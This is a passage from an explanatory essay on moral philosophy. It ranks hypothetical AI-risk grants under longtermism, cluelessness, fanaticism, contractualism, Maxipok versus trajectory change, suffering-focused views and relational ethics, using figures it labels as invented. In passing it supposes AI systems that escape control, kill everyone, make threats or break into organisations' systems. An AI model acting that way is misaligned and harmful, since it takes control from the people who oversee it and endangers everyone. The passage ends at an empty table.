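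The adviser also doesn't have to be confident that the risk will fall. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the dangerous period lasts two centuries and the risk then drops to 0.01%, and a 99% chance that it stays at 10%. A is again worth about 8 million life-years. If the chance of a fall is 10%, A is worth 73 million. The figure stays near 800,000 only if the adviser is almost certain that no such fall will happen, and weaknesses in the arguments for a fall don't justify that certainty. But most of A's value would then come from an unlikely future, which leads to some of the other objections to longtermism.

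### Acting without knowing the long-run effects

Even a shopping trip can change who meets whom and therefore who is born centuries later. If the adviser has no idea whether A's long-run effects are good or bad, the number of future people gives no reason to fund A. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. Greaves wrote a paper about it in 2016, and Andreas Mogensen and others have raised it since.

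Greaves thinks that in trivial decisions the unknown effects cancel out, since a shopping trip is about as likely to prevent the birth of a future tyrant as to cause it. Greaves and MacAskill argue that AI safety research is different because it aims at a particular result. They think it is too pessimistic to say such research is no more likely to succeed than to backfire.

Cases are harder when there are good reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Better safety techniques could prevent a catastrophe, but they could also tempt reckless developers to launch earlier. Suppose the evidence on A fits anything from a rise in extinction risk of 1 in 10 million to a fall of 3 in 10 million. An adviser who takes the midpoint gets a fall of 1 in 10 million, the invented figure for A. Some philosophers think an adviser with such poor evidence should keep the whole range instead of choosing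 a number within it. With 100 trillion lives at stake, A's effect would then be anywhere from 10 million lives lost to 30 million saved, and the adviser could not say whether A was better than B.

Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any reasonable range of estimates would include ones low enough to put AI safety below bednets, though they are less sure of this than of their claim about a single best estimate. Whether they are right depends on the grant. We can be more confident that testing models for dangerous behaviour does some good than that a new training method does, since developers might use the method to build more powerful systems.

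There may also be considerations that nobody has thought of yet. Greaves and MacAskill imagine a longtermist in the Middle Ages who had no idea how valuable science would become and supported spreading Christianity by force. They reply that people can only act on the evidence they have, and can set aside some probability for possibilities they haven't imagined. Thorstad is less reassured, arguing that if researchers overlooked three important factors in the value of preventing extinction, they have probably overlooked others, and the next one could change the answer again.

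None of this clearly favours B, though. A pandemic that killed 100 million people would also change all later history in ways nobody could predict. An adviser who ignores those effects when assessing B needs a reason to count them when assessing A.

Greaves and MacAskill suggest two other responses to ignorance. A funder could pay for research into what would help the far future, or invest the money until someone finds out. Investing makes little sense if Rodriguez is right that within 12 to 18 months companies could build AI systems nobody can control. Part of the $10 million could still pay for quick studies of whether grants like A work.

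### Tiny chances of vast benefits

Suppose someone can either save 1,000 people for certain or take a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion people. The gamble saves 1,000 times as many people in expectation, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the 1,000 people will die. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it always prefers the gamble when the prize is big enough. Several philosophers, including Bradley Monton, reject such theories. Greaves and MacAskill consider this one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

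Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown why fanaticism is hard to avoid. Suppose someone with a guaranteed benefit can trade it for a slightly smaller chance of a much larger one, and then gets the same kind of offer many times. Each trade looks reasonable, but someone who accepts them all ends up with a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. To avoid that, they have to refuse one of the trades, however large the new prize is and however small the drop in probability. Hayden Wilkinson has argued that avoiding fanaticism leads to problems so serious that it is better to accept it.

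A simple way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore any probability below some threshold. With a threshold of 1 in a million, the adviser would drop A, which has a 1 in 10 million chance of preventing its disaster, and C, at 1 in 2 million, but keep B, at 1 in 100,000. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the adviser would also drop B, leaving only the legal aid in option D. So someone who dislikes long shots has a reason to prefer D to B as well as to A.

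These probabilities are not absurdly small by everyday standards. Few people would call it fanatical to wear a seat belt, which lowers a driver's risk of death by about 1 in 10 million on a 150-mile journey, judging by the accident figures that Greaves and MacAskill use.

Thresholds also give strange results when people pool their money. If $10 million lowers the risk by 1 in 10 million, a donor who gives $10,000 lowers it by 1 in 10 billion. With a threshold of 1 in a billion, 1,000 such donors should each ignore option A, but a foundation that pooled their money should consider it. Greaves and MacAskill accept that the worry about fanaticism is stronger for individuals than for society. For a grant of $10 million, the chance of preventing extinction is not small enough to dismiss. The adviser should be more careful with the part of A's value that also depends on an unlikely fall in later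 risk.

### The claims of people who may never exist

Contractualists ask whether a person could justify a choice to everyone it affects. They compare individual complaints instead of adding up benefits, so a weak complaint from each of a trillion people need not outweigh a strong complaint from one. The philosopher Emma Curran argues in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* that contractualism is largely incompatible with longtermism.

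In the adviser's case, option A gives each possible future person a 1 in 10 million chance of an 80-year life, which is worth about four minutes. Each person helped by option D gains three months. A contractualist who compares prospects in advance would choose D, however many future people there are. *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, an online essay, uses similar reasoning to support the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets. The essay measures cost-effectiveness by the strength of the moral claims that each dollar meets.

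Curran (2025) extends the argument beyond contractualism to other views that are sceptical about adding up small benefits. She argues that future people's claims on work against catastrophic risks are usually very weak, whether judged by people's prospects in advance or by how things might turn out. According to an online *Summary* of her paper, she does not treat future lives as less valuable. Her conclusion depends on how uncertain it is that the work will help anyone. Her objection would therefore be much weaker against a project very likely to prevent a catastrophe. It also counts against B, which gives everyone alive less than three minutes.

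Some critics object instead that people who don't exist yet have no claims when a choice affects who will be born. Greaves and MacAskill reply with the example of climate change. Most of the expected damage will fall on people not yet born, and any serious climate policy will affect who those people are. If people whose existence depends on the policy had no claims, governments would have little duty to prevent that damage.

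This is a good reply to the objection about identity, but it doesn't answer Curran. Climate policy protects future people from likely harms, whereas option A offers each of them a remote chance of being saved. To answer her, longtermists have to go back to examples such as voting, where each person's expected benefit is also tiny. Contractualists can say that voters have other duties to their fellow citizens, such as doing their fair share. The foundation has no obvious duty of that kind to people a million years from now.

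### The case for option A without longtermism

An adviser may have good reason to fund A even if they reject longtermism. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to show that governments should do much more to prevent nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters.

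Shulman and Thornley also argue that a democratic government can't base its policy on a prominent longtermist argument, because it would require too great a sacrifice from people alive now. If 100 trillion future lives are at stake, reducing extinction risk by 1 in 10 million saves an expected 10 million lives. A government that relied on that figure alone would accept the deaths of 9 million of its own citizens in exchange. They propose that governments instead fund whatever passes a cost-benefit test, with an allowance for what citizens would willingly pay to help future generations.

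On the invented figures, A easily passes such a test. It prevents one expected death for every $12,500, while the US government typically spends about $9.5 million to save a life. Even if the government counted only its own citizens, who are about 4% of the world's population, A would cost about $310,000 per American death prevented, and it would still pass if it were 30 times less effective than the table assumes.

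This argument supports more government spending on A, but it doesn't put A first for the foundation. Governments can fund every project that passes the test, whereas the foundation has only $10 million. For people alive now, B still does slightly more good than A, and the best health charities do more than either.

The level of risk affects the case based on people alive today differently from the longtermist one. Suppose A removes one millionth of this century's extinction risk. If that risk is 10%, A is worth 32,000 life-years to people alive now, and if it is 50%, A is worth 160,000. If the risk never falls, A's total value to present and future people is 800,000 life-years at either level of risk. So an adviser who thinks the danger is very high has a stronger reason to fund A for the sake of people alive today, but needs a separate argument that the danger will pass before counting a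 vast future in A's value.

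## Choosing between preventing extinction and improving the future

Two advisers can agree that the far future matters most and still recommend different grants. One might choose option A, research to prevent loss of control, because extinction would remove the whole future. The other might choose option C, work to prevent the use of AI to seize power, because a permanent tyranny would make the future much worse. When the adviser counted 100 trillion future people, C was worth the equivalent of 25 million lives and A 10 million. Yet longtermists have mostly concentrated on survival, as MacAskill notes in Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*.

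### Maxipok and the assumption behind it

Bostrom proposed the best-known rule for this choice, Maxipok. Under this rule, impartial altruists should maximise the probability of an "OK" outcome, meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. He offered it as a rule of thumb, though in 2003 he had written that minimising existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for a standard kind of utilitarian.

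Someone who follows Maxipok ignores trajectory change, a lasting change in how good the future is if humanity avoids existential catastrophe. That makes sense if possible futures fall into two groups, one nearly worthless and the other nearly as good as possible. A grant could then do lasting good only by making a future in the good group more likely. Bostrom accepted that existential risk would be a less useful concept if futures varied continuously between these extremes.

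In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue against Maxipok and the two-group assumption, which they call Dichotomy. They don't dispute the importance of the far future, but they think longtermists have overlooked other ways to improve it.

### Separating survival from quality

Let P be the probability that humanity avoids existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if it does. If a catastrophe leaves a future worth nothing, the expected value of the future is P × K. Write Pb and Kb for the baseline, in which the foundation wastes its money, and Px and Kx for the situation after a grant. The grant's effect is

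PxKx − PbKb

Subtracting PxKb and adding it back leaves the total unchanged and separates it into two parts:

(Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

MacAskill and Assadi call (Px − Pb)Kb the existential impact, because it comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. They call Px(Kx − Kb) the trajectory impact, because it comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe happens.

In their main example, small terrorist groups have biological weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut this century's risk of extinction from 1% to 0. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable for as long as civilisation lasts. If surviving without the government is worth 100, the existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 100, a gain of 1. The trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100), a loss of 5. The government therefore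 lowers the future's expected value by 4, but someone who followed Maxipok would support it.

The answer depends on how long the danger lasts. If terrorists posed a 1% risk of extinction in every century, humanity would have only a 94% chance of surviving six centuries without the government. If the government removed all of that risk, it would be the better choice, because it would reduce the future's value by only 5%. The example still shows that preventing extinction can sacrifice too much of the future's value.

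The same method can be used to compare A with C. Suppose P is 0.9. Option A raises P by 1 in 10 million, which is worth 1 × 10⁻⁷ of K. Option C lowers the chance of a tyranny that would halve the future's value by 1 in 2 million, which raises K by 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ of K. Since this matters only if humanity avoids extinction, the adviser multiplies by 0.9 and gets about 2.25 × 10⁻⁷. C is therefore more than twice as good as A, and it would remain better as long as the tyranny destroyed more than about 22% of the future's value.

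Under Maxipok, A comes first, because C does nothing to prevent extinction. But if the tyranny itself counts as an existential catastrophe, C would lower the probability of catastrophe by about 4.5 in 10 million and would rank far above A. MacAskill and Assadi count a permanent global totalitarian regime as an existential catastrophe. However, Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of their paper, describes an existential catastrophe as one that makes the future roughly as bad as extinction, and the hypothetical tyranny leaves half the value intact. So under Maxipok, the ranking of A and C depends on the definition of "existential catastrophe", even when everyone agrees about what the tyranny would be like.

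Trajectory change could also raise the longtermist value of option B, the safeguards against biological attack. The adviser had set that value at zero by assuming that humanity would recover completely from the pandemic. But B lowers the chance of that pandemic by 1 in 100,000, a much larger change than A or C makes. B would match C if the pandemic left the future just 2.5% worse, for example by making governments permanently more authoritarian, and the adviser has no good way to tell a loss of that size from none.

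### Whether good futures are all alike

Someone might defend Dichotomy by arguing that any reasonably good civilisation will keep improving until it is close to the best possible. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which captures any object that comes close enough. They object that an immortal dictator could discover what is morally right and not care, or could avoid moral arguments for fear of changing his mind.

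Wealth might make people more altruistic. A person can enjoy only so many houses, but a moral project can always use more money, so very rich people with even a slight wish to do good might eventually spend nearly everything on such projects. MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish wants have no limit either. If many people each want to be the richest person alive, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. People who do spend their money on moral projects may also be wrong about morality and, for example, build endless temples to their god.

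Another defence is that there may be an upper limit to how good a future can be, and that most surviving civilisations would come close to it. Few people would trade a future of 100 billion very happy people living in peace on a restored Earth for a 0.1% chance of a much better future and a 99.9% chance of extinction. A limit would also stop tiny chances of enormous benefits from dominating every decision.

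The limit would have to be low enough for most surviving civilisations to approach it, but high enough that today's world hasn't reached it. MacAskill and Assadi also doubt that there is a matching limit to how bad things can get, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. If only goodness has a limit, the worst futures could be far worse than the best ones are good. Civilisation could reach roughly 10²² star systems. If one happy solar system is near the limit, a chance of more than 1 in 10²² that someone fills all those systems with suffering would make humanity's survival bad in expectation, which would be a reason to reject Maxipok.

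In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, a written debate hosted by Tremlett (2025), MacAskill said it seemed wrong to accept a 90% chance of extinction for a 10% chance of a good society 20 times as large. Someone who adds up welfare should take that gamble, because it doubles the expected total. MacAskill thinks views on which extra welfare counts for less and less also have serious problems, and he doesn't claim to have a satisfactory alternative.

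Dichotomy could also be true if the best way to use resources were vastly better than almost any other, which MacAskill and Assadi take to mean at least 1,000 times better. A civilisation would then create enormous value if it did the best thing and comparatively little if it did anything else. In one survey they cite, more than half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But people's perception of light, sound and weight grows much more slowly than the stimulus, which suggests that pleasure may not vary so widely. Most people would also probably prefer ten years as good as their best moments to three days of the best possible experience followed by years of neutral existence. Since humans didn't evolve to be as happy as possible, none of this evidence shows what other minds could feel, and MacAskill and Assadi remain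 undecided.

### Divided resources and uncertainty

Even if the best use of resources is 1,000 times better than the rest, different groups may control different shares of the future's resources. If a quarter of all resources go to people who use them in the best way, the future has about a quarter of its possible value. MacAskill and Assadi argue that the future could therefore have any level of value between almost none and the most possible, and that a funder could improve it by slightly increasing the share controlled by people with better values.

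This argument is weaker if there are very many groups, because their differences would tend to average out and one funder could do little to change the average. Dichotomy would still be false, but preventing extinction might be the only thing worth funding.

Uncertainty also counts against Dichotomy, because nobody knows whether civilisations converge on good values or whether goodness has a limit. An adviser who gives some probability to Dichotomy and some to a wide spread of futures should therefore see a real chance of middling outcomes. Option C would still beat A unless the tyranny in C had more than about a 56% chance of reforming itself early enough to lose almost nothing.

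A supporter of Maxipok could reply that the stakes are higher if Dichotomy is true, so it should dominate the calculation even if it is unlikely. MacAskill and Assadi object that, by the same reasoning, the most extreme theories would dominate unless probability falls steeply as theories become more extreme. Someone who gives extra weight to the theory that the best use of resources is 1,000 times better must give still more to the theory that it is 100,000 times better, and then more again to one with a factor of 10 billion.

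### Whether other changes can last

Maxipok could be right for a different reason, which is that extinction is permanent, while empires fall and values change, so perhaps everything except extinction eventually stops mattering. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this would support preventing only the end of civilisation, which is a narrower goal than Maxipok. It would also weaken the case for option A, because AI systems that killed everyone could carry on a civilisation of their own.

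They also think some changes could last as long as extinction. An AI system that enforces a constitution could keep backups in many places and check its goals against the original version. Groups that settle other star systems might be able to hold them indefinitely, because attackers would have to cross enormous distances. A ruler who takes power before such technology exists could still benefit from it. For example, a dictator who is secure for only ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and develop advanced AI during those twenty years.

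This is the main longtermist argument for C. It only requires stopping one person or group from making their power permanent, not designing a perfect society.

In the debate that Tremlett hosted, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen raised the problem of persistence with MacAskill, worrying that improvements to values and institutions would fade unless something locked them in. MacAskill replied that lock-in this century is "quite a bit more likely" than extinction. Mogensen's instinct was that extinction is at least as likely, though he said he hadn't thought about it much. Neither gave evidence that could settle the question.

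The participants also meant different things by extinction. MacAskill put the chance that intelligent life from Earth passes a point of no return this century at perhaps 1% to 5%. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thought that without a global moratorium, misaligned AI had about a 90% chance of destroying all life on Earth. He didn't think AI successors would count as survivors. Someone who agrees with Colbourn should use a P much lower than 0.9. At a P of 0.1, C's effect falls to 0.25 × 10⁻⁷ of K, and A comes first.

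C's figure also assumes that a free society would last as long as the tyranny. In the simple model Thorstad uses, the future is worth the value of one century divided by the risk of extinction per century. A tyranny that halved both the value of each century and the risk would leave the total unchanged, so preventing it would add no value to the far future. If the tyrant's surveillance cut the risk by more than half, someone who cared only about total welfare would have to prefer the tyranny.

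### How much better the future could be

MacAskill makes a broader case for trajectory change in Forethought's *Better Futures* (2025), an essay series he wrote partly with Fin Moorhouse and Philip Trammell. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* (Brobin, 2026) quotes his central example, in which humanity has an 80% chance of survival but a surviving civilisation would achieve only 10% of what it could. Removing all risk to survival would gain 20% × 10%, or 2% of the value of the best possible future. Making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 80% × 90%, or 72%. Raising the quality of those futures from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as removing all risk to survival.

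MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a surviving civilisation could achieve little of the future's possible value because that value may be the product of many factors, such as how many people exist and how society treats digital minds. If a civilisation scores 90% on each of ten factors, it ends up with only 35% of the possible value. They also point out that earlier societies practised slavery and genocide, and that later ones could make equally serious moral mistakes.

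The 2% and 72% measure the size of each problem, but the adviser still needs to know what the next dollar would achieve. MacAskill says in *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) that improving surviving futures is probably less tractable than preventing catastrophe, though larger and more neglected. In the debate that Tremlett hosted, MacAskill explains why he thinks neglect matters more. He uses the government's usual value for a statistical life to calculate that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to reduce by 0.1 percentage points the risk of a catastrophe that killed them all. He says hardly anyone would pay to ensure that people make good use of distant star systems. Other participants doubted that a figure meant for much smaller risks could show what the public would pay to prevent extinction.

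MacAskill also recalls that work on AI takeover seemed almost hopeless a decade ago, and that dozens of organisations now do it. This is only partly reassuring. It shows that people in a new field can learn to use money and staff, but nobody yet knows how much those organisations have reduced the risk.

### Replies from critics

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who has often written about existential risk on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks MacAskill and Assadi argue against too strong a version of Maxipok. In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, he argues that Maxipok is a heuristic and so can't be true or false. He would judge it by how often it is good advice compared with other simple rules, and one counterexample, such as the world government, does little to settle that.

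He also proposes a weaker form of Dichotomy, that most lasting changes for the worse would leave the future with less than 10% of its potential value. Those changes would then count as existential catastrophes, which someone following Maxipok would try to prevent. The invented tyranny in option C would not qualify because it leaves half the value intact. But a real tyranny could destroy more than 90% of the future's value, in which case Cotton-Barratt and MacAskill could both fund work to prevent it. They would still disagree about smaller losses, such as the 5% in the world-government example.

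His most practical criticism is that MacAskill and Assadi suggest other kinds of work without showing that pursuing them would do more good than following Maxipok. This is a fair point, because a funder can roughly judge whether a project makes a pandemic less likely, but would find it much harder to tell whether a treaty makes the next million years better.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, an online essay, raises a similar objection. MacAskill gives good reasons to think that some events this century will have permanent effects, but doesn't show that anyone can predict whether those effects will be good. People who lived forever might hold on to power and stop society from changing, or they might become wiser than anyone alive today. A treaty on space might prevent a harmful land grab, or it might stop later governments from agreeing on a better one. This objection applies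 less to Option C than to most trajectory changes, because there is more reason to think a permanent tyranny would be bad than to think any particular space treaty would be good.

Tyler John advises philanthropists and wrote his doctoral dissertation partly on the case for trajectory change. In the debate that Tremlett hosted, he raised the political worry that trajectory changes are "just longterm power grabs by people with a certain set of ...", though he called this description cynical and oversimplified. It fits a project to put people with the right morals in charge of AI much better than one to stop anyone from taking complete control. If the foundation funds C, it should therefore support checks that would also bind its own allies.

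### When preventing suffering comes first

The argument so far assumes that survival is good. People with suffering-focused views think that preventing suffering matters much more than creating happiness, and some think it always comes first. They worry most about s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an enormous scale. A civilisation that settled other planets could take factory farming with it or create vast numbers of digital minds that suffer.

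Suppose 99% of the people in a future are happy and 1% are miserable. Most people would call that an excellent future, but someone who thinks that preventing one miserable life matters more than creating 99 happy ones would consider it worse than an empty universe. On that view, raising the probability of surviving to reach this future makes the expected outcome worse. Kruus argues in *Axiological Cluelessness* that people may not know whether the long-term future is good or bad on balance, which is a problem for anyone who assumes that it is good.

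Suffering-focused advisers may still have reason to support option A. The formula gives an existential catastrophe a value of zero, but AI systems that killed everyone might settle other planets themselves. They could create suffering minds to run simulations, do useful work or threaten rivals. If U is the value of a future under such systems, the benefit of avoiding it is (Px − Pb)(Kb − U). This is positive whenever the AI-run future would be worse than the human one, even if both are bad.

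The details of A matter more on a suffering-focused view. Research that gives an AI system almost the right goals could be worse than no research, because a system that wants to create happy minds but misunderstands happiness might create huge numbers of miserable ones. Advisers who hold this view would therefore prefer research that lets people correct a system's mistakes, or that stops AI systems from making and carrying out threats. They have less reason to fund protection against extinction from pandemics, since a pandemic that killed everyone would leave no AI systems to spread suffering.

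Many people find it hard to accept that extinction could be better than a mostly happy future. Very good futures may also be more likely than very bad ones, since many people would try to bring about a very good future and few would want a very bad one. Suffering-focused writers commonly reject any attempt to make extinction more likely. They point out that they could be wrong about ethics, and that people with different values gain more by cooperating than by undermining each other's work. Both are reasons to look for projects that prevent terrible futures without preventing good ones.

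### What each position would fund

| Priority | Work it favours | Closest option |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid existential catastrophe (Maxipok) | Research on keeping AI under human control | A, or C if the tyranny counts as a catastrophe |
| Improve what becomes permanent | Limits on how much power any company, country or person can gain through AI | C |
| Delay what becomes permanent | Slower AI development, treaties that expire unless governments renew them, a temporary ban on claiming resources in space | E |
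| Prevent the worst suffering | Research on AI systems that people can correct and that don't make threats | Part of A |

Option F could also affect which laws on digital minds become permanent, if early ones stay in force. MacAskill and Assadi want longtermists to consider any event where decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%, and suggest the rights of digital beings as an example. That threshold applies to the event as a whole, so a $10 million grant could be worthwhile even though its own effect is thousands of times smaller.

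Some projects would help with one priority but hinder another. Brobin reports that MacAskill's suggestions include slowing the rapid growth in AI abilities and making sure that democracies win the race to advanced AI, but a country trying to win has a strong reason not to slow down. Putting all advanced AI development under one government might make loss of control less likely but give that government the means to seize permanent power. If such a project lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 10 million, as option A does, but raised the chance of the tyranny by more than about 1 in 4.5 million, it would do more harm than good.

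## Ranking by relationships and responsibilities

The rankings so far have all depended on how much better or worse each grant would make the world. Relational ethicists think an adviser who considers only that leaves out much of morality, such as who caused a harm, who profits from it and what the people involved owe one another. According to Vandieken (2022), the Western philosophers T. M. Scanlon, Stephen Darwall and R. Jay Wallace similarly hold that morality is mainly about how people relate to one another rather than what they bring about. On this view, to wrong someone is to damage a basic relationship with them.

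Metz (2022), in *A Relational Moral Theory*, counts much African thought, Confucianism, the ethics of care and some of Karl Marx's ideas as relational. People who hold these views disagree about which relationships matter and why, which can change which AI risk work gets funded.

### Metz's principle of right action

Thaddeus Metz, an American philosopher who works in South Africa, has used ideas from African ethics to build a general theory of right action, which he offers to people everywhere as a rival to utilitarianism. He doesn't claim that it describes the beliefs of any particular African people, and he says there is no single African ethic.

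Molefe (2017), in *Relational Ethics and Partiality*, quotes an early version of Metz's principle, on which an act is right "just insofar as it is a way of living harmoniously or prizing communal relationships". Metz has friendship and family life in mind, and he thinks such relationships have two parts, which he calls identity and solidarity.

Identity means sharing a way of life, which people do when they think of themselves as "we", enjoy belonging together and cooperate for one another's sake. Solidarity means caring for others' quality of life by trying to understand their goals, sympathising with them and acting to make their lives go better. Woodard explains in *Metz on the Common Good and the Relational Theory* that this includes helping someone become a better person as well as making them better off. Neighbours who celebrate every festival together but ignore a sick resident have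 identity without solidarity, while a stranger who pays for the resident's treatment and never meets her shows solidarity without identity.

Molefe objects that Metz's early version places value in the relationship rather than the person. A father who sees his daughter drowning should be thinking about her, not about their relationship. Metz's later versions largely avoid this problem. Segun, in *Are certain African ethical values at risk from artificial intelligence?*, quotes a 2016 version in which a right act "prizes other persons in virtue of their natural capacity to relate harmoniously". On this version, the daughter herself has value because of that capacity, which a stranger's child also has.

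Woodard points out that Metz wants people to honour this capacity, not to promote it. An adviser who wanted to promote communal relationships would try to produce as many good ones as possible, and would soon be comparing totals again. Option A, research against loss of control, would look very attractive, because extinction would end every human relationship. An adviser who wanted to honour the capacity would instead ask how the foundation should treat the people it deals with. It should avoid damaging their ability to relate to others, form relationships with them where it can, and help them form their own.

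### Metz's four reasons against maximising utility

Metz applies his ideas to AI in a chapter of Okyere-Manu's *African Values, Ethics, and Technology* (2021). He gives four reasons why programmers should not design machines to maximise utility (total welfare). Some of these reasons matter more than others for a budget, because the adviser is deciding which work to pay for rather than how a machine will treat the people it interacts with.

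The first concerns dignity. Suppose a self-driving car is carrying two badly injured passengers, and can reach the hospital in time only by running over a pedestrian. A machine that maximised utility would kill the pedestrian to save the passengers. Metz thinks that would violate the pedestrian's dignity, whether dignity comes from membership of a community or from vital force, a divine energy that many African thinkers believe is present in everything.

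Dignity, like side constraints, matters here mainly for how grantees work, since none of options A to D uses anyone as a means. Segun describes technology companies that extract data from Africa without informed consent and pay poor wages to the workers who label it. An adviser could refuse to fund safety research that relied on such practices, however many QALYs it was expected to produce.

Metz's argument from group rights is more directly relevant. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, adopted in 1981, gives peoples a right to resist domination. Metz imagines foreign powers enslaving a small African people to mine minerals for their own economies. If enough foreigners benefited, a weapon designed to maximise utility could help the enslavers. He thinks it should help the people who resist, however few they are.

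Group rights support option C, work against the use of AI to seize power, even if the tyranny would do little harm to welfare. In the invented figures, each person alive now loses 4 QALYs under the tyranny. If the tyrant kept everyone healthy and comfortable enough that they lost none, a utilitarian who counted only people alive now would have no reason to fund C. Someone who accepts group rights would still have a reason, because every people on Earth would be under the tyrant's control.

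"Family first" is the hardest of the four to apply to a budget. Metz says a household robot should, by default, save its owner's mother before a visitor, even if the visitor is younger and healthier. But foundation trustees are not spending their own time or money, and Metz calls it "patently unjust" for officials to use public money to benefit their families or racial group at everyone else's expense. A foundation can still have its own relationships, such as with a community it has worked in for years. In *Cross-cultural and Applied Ethics in the Light of a Relational Moral Theory* (2025), a reply to his critics, Metz says a firm should treat its long and strong ties as one factor in deciding whom to help.

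His last reason concerns self-sacrifice. If a hungry mother would get slightly more good from a meal than her hungry son, a strict utilitarian has to say she should eat it herself. Metz thinks she is allowed to give it to him. But she is giving up only her own welfare. People alive today might agree to make sacrifices for later generations, but the adviser has no right to make that choice for them.

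### Where other relational views differ

Care ethicists also start from relationships, but they generally avoid general theories of right action such as Metz's. Virginia Held, one of the best-known, starts from the needs of particular people who depend on us, as a child depends on a parent. She thinks emotions like sympathy help people see what they should do. *Ethics of care*, a short online summary, adds that care ethicists prefer dialogue among the people affected to solitary reflection.

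The political theorist Joan Tronto treats care as a practice with several stages. Someone has to notice a need, take responsibility for it, do the work competently, and find out from the person receiving care whether it helped. A foundation that funds option D (audits and legal aid) could do well at the first three stages and fail at the last. Its lawyers might win many cases without anyone asking whether the clients still wanted the loans by then.

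The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane applies relational ethics to what she calls algorithmic injustice. She argues that most proposed remedies are technical and don't start from the communities that suffer most. She wants people to understand why a harmful pattern exists before they try to predict it more accurately. If a loan-scoring program makes as many mistakes about one group as another, an auditor might be satisfied, but someone who followed Birhane would also ask why one group has less money and whether the lender should be scoring people this way at all. Her account focuses more on power than Metz's and doesn't depend on a single principle.

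African philosophers also disagree with each other. Segun contrasts Metz's theory with the view of Ifeanyi Menkiti, Augustine Shutte and others, who think people should enter into community with others in order to become fully human. Metz objects that people should help someone because it is good for that person, rather than because it makes the helper a better person.

The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye starts from the common good, the basic goods that everyone in a community needs. Woodard explains that, for Gyekye, people should promote these goods without violating individual rights. Everyone needs to survive and be safe from tyranny, so a follower of Gyekye could rank A, B (safeguards against AI-assisted biological attacks) and C above D (legal aid for 20,000 people). But a fair legal system is also a common good, so D would be a stronger option if its cases improved the law for everyone.

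### Questions the adviser can ask

These views suggest questions that the original table of QALYs left out, but they don't provide a formula. An adviser might start with answers like those below.

| Option | Who is already harmed? | Who causes or profits from the harm? | Who can speak for themselves? | Which relationships are at stake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Organisations whose systems AI agents have broken into | Companies that build very capable AI | People alive now, but not future generations | All of them, if humanity dies out |
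| B | Few people, if any, so far | Attackers, and companies whose models help them | People alive now | Those of the people who die, and trust among survivors |
| C | People whose governments already use AI to control them | Rulers and their suppliers | Often only exiles, because speaking out is dangerous | Those between rulers and subjects, and among subjects |
| D | People wrongly refused jobs or loans | Employers, lenders and software companies | The people harmed, if they know a program was involved | Those between the people harmed and the institutions they depend on |

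The people who are easiest to consult may not be the worst off. Gwagwa, Kazim and Hilliard (2022), in *The role of the African value of Ubuntu in global AI inclusion*, describe three groups whom AI developers tend to overlook: people who are in no database, people who are only partly represented because they have little access to digital services, and people who are in the databases but are too poor to interest governments or companies. An audit of a lender's decisions, for example, would miss anyone who never had enough of a record to apply. Gwagwa and colleagues say Africans should be asked explicitly how, and on what terms, they want to be included in the development of AI.

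The adviser should also ask who ought to pay. If AI companies create the danger in A and profit from it, there is a good case that they should pay for the safety research, leaving the foundation's money for people nobody else will help. But if the companies refuse, everyone stays in danger. The foundation could then fund the research itself, or fund legal and political work to make the companies pay.

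What the foundation owes people also depends on the kind of relationship it has with them. In *Relational Moral Philosophy Needs Relational Moral Psychology*, a review of Metz's book, Calcott and Earp draw on the psychologist Margaret Clark's distinction between communal and exchange relationships. Friends help each other according to need without keeping close accounts, while customers and suppliers do keep accounts and may not welcome friendliness, such as a plumber's advice about a customer's love life. Someone a lender has treated unfairly may want a corrected record and compensation, not a closer relationship with the lender or a foundation.

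### When D, C or A comes first

The relational case for D is strong because the wrong has already happened. An identifiable company has treated identifiable people unfairly, and they can say what would put it right. No employee meant them any harm, but in the 2025 reply, Metz accepts the philosopher Mary Carman's suggestion that institutions are "quasi-agents" and can fail to respect people even when no individual is at fault. When an applicant wins her case, she gets her loan and the lender has to answer to her, but the figure of 0.25 QALY leaves out the lender's accountability.

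C can rank high because domination damages relationships. Even a dictator today needs soldiers and officials who could refuse to obey. A ruler with the AI police and army that Greaves and MacAskill describe would need much less cooperation from anyone. Subjects would also struggle to trust one another, since any conversation might reach the police. On Metz's account, such a regime would make it very difficult for people to share a way of life or show solidarity, regardless of its effect on their health.

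The case for A is that extinction would end every relationship, including any in which someone still owed compensation to the people in D. A company that exposes everyone to a risk of death for its own profit, without asking them, also wrongs them now, even if the disaster never happens. Someone who sees A this way might prefer work that makes AI companies answerable to outsiders over research that only the companies can use.

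A utilitarian who counts only people alive now would rank B first, but the relational case for B is weaker than for the other options. The people most responsible for the harm would be attackers who may not exist yet, and no one is waiting for the foundation to right a wrong. A care ethicist might still rank B higher, because few people have more urgent needs than the victims of a pandemic.

The foundation's own history can decide the order. The next table adds an invented fact about the foundation in each row.

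| Fact about the foundation | Option with the strongest claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
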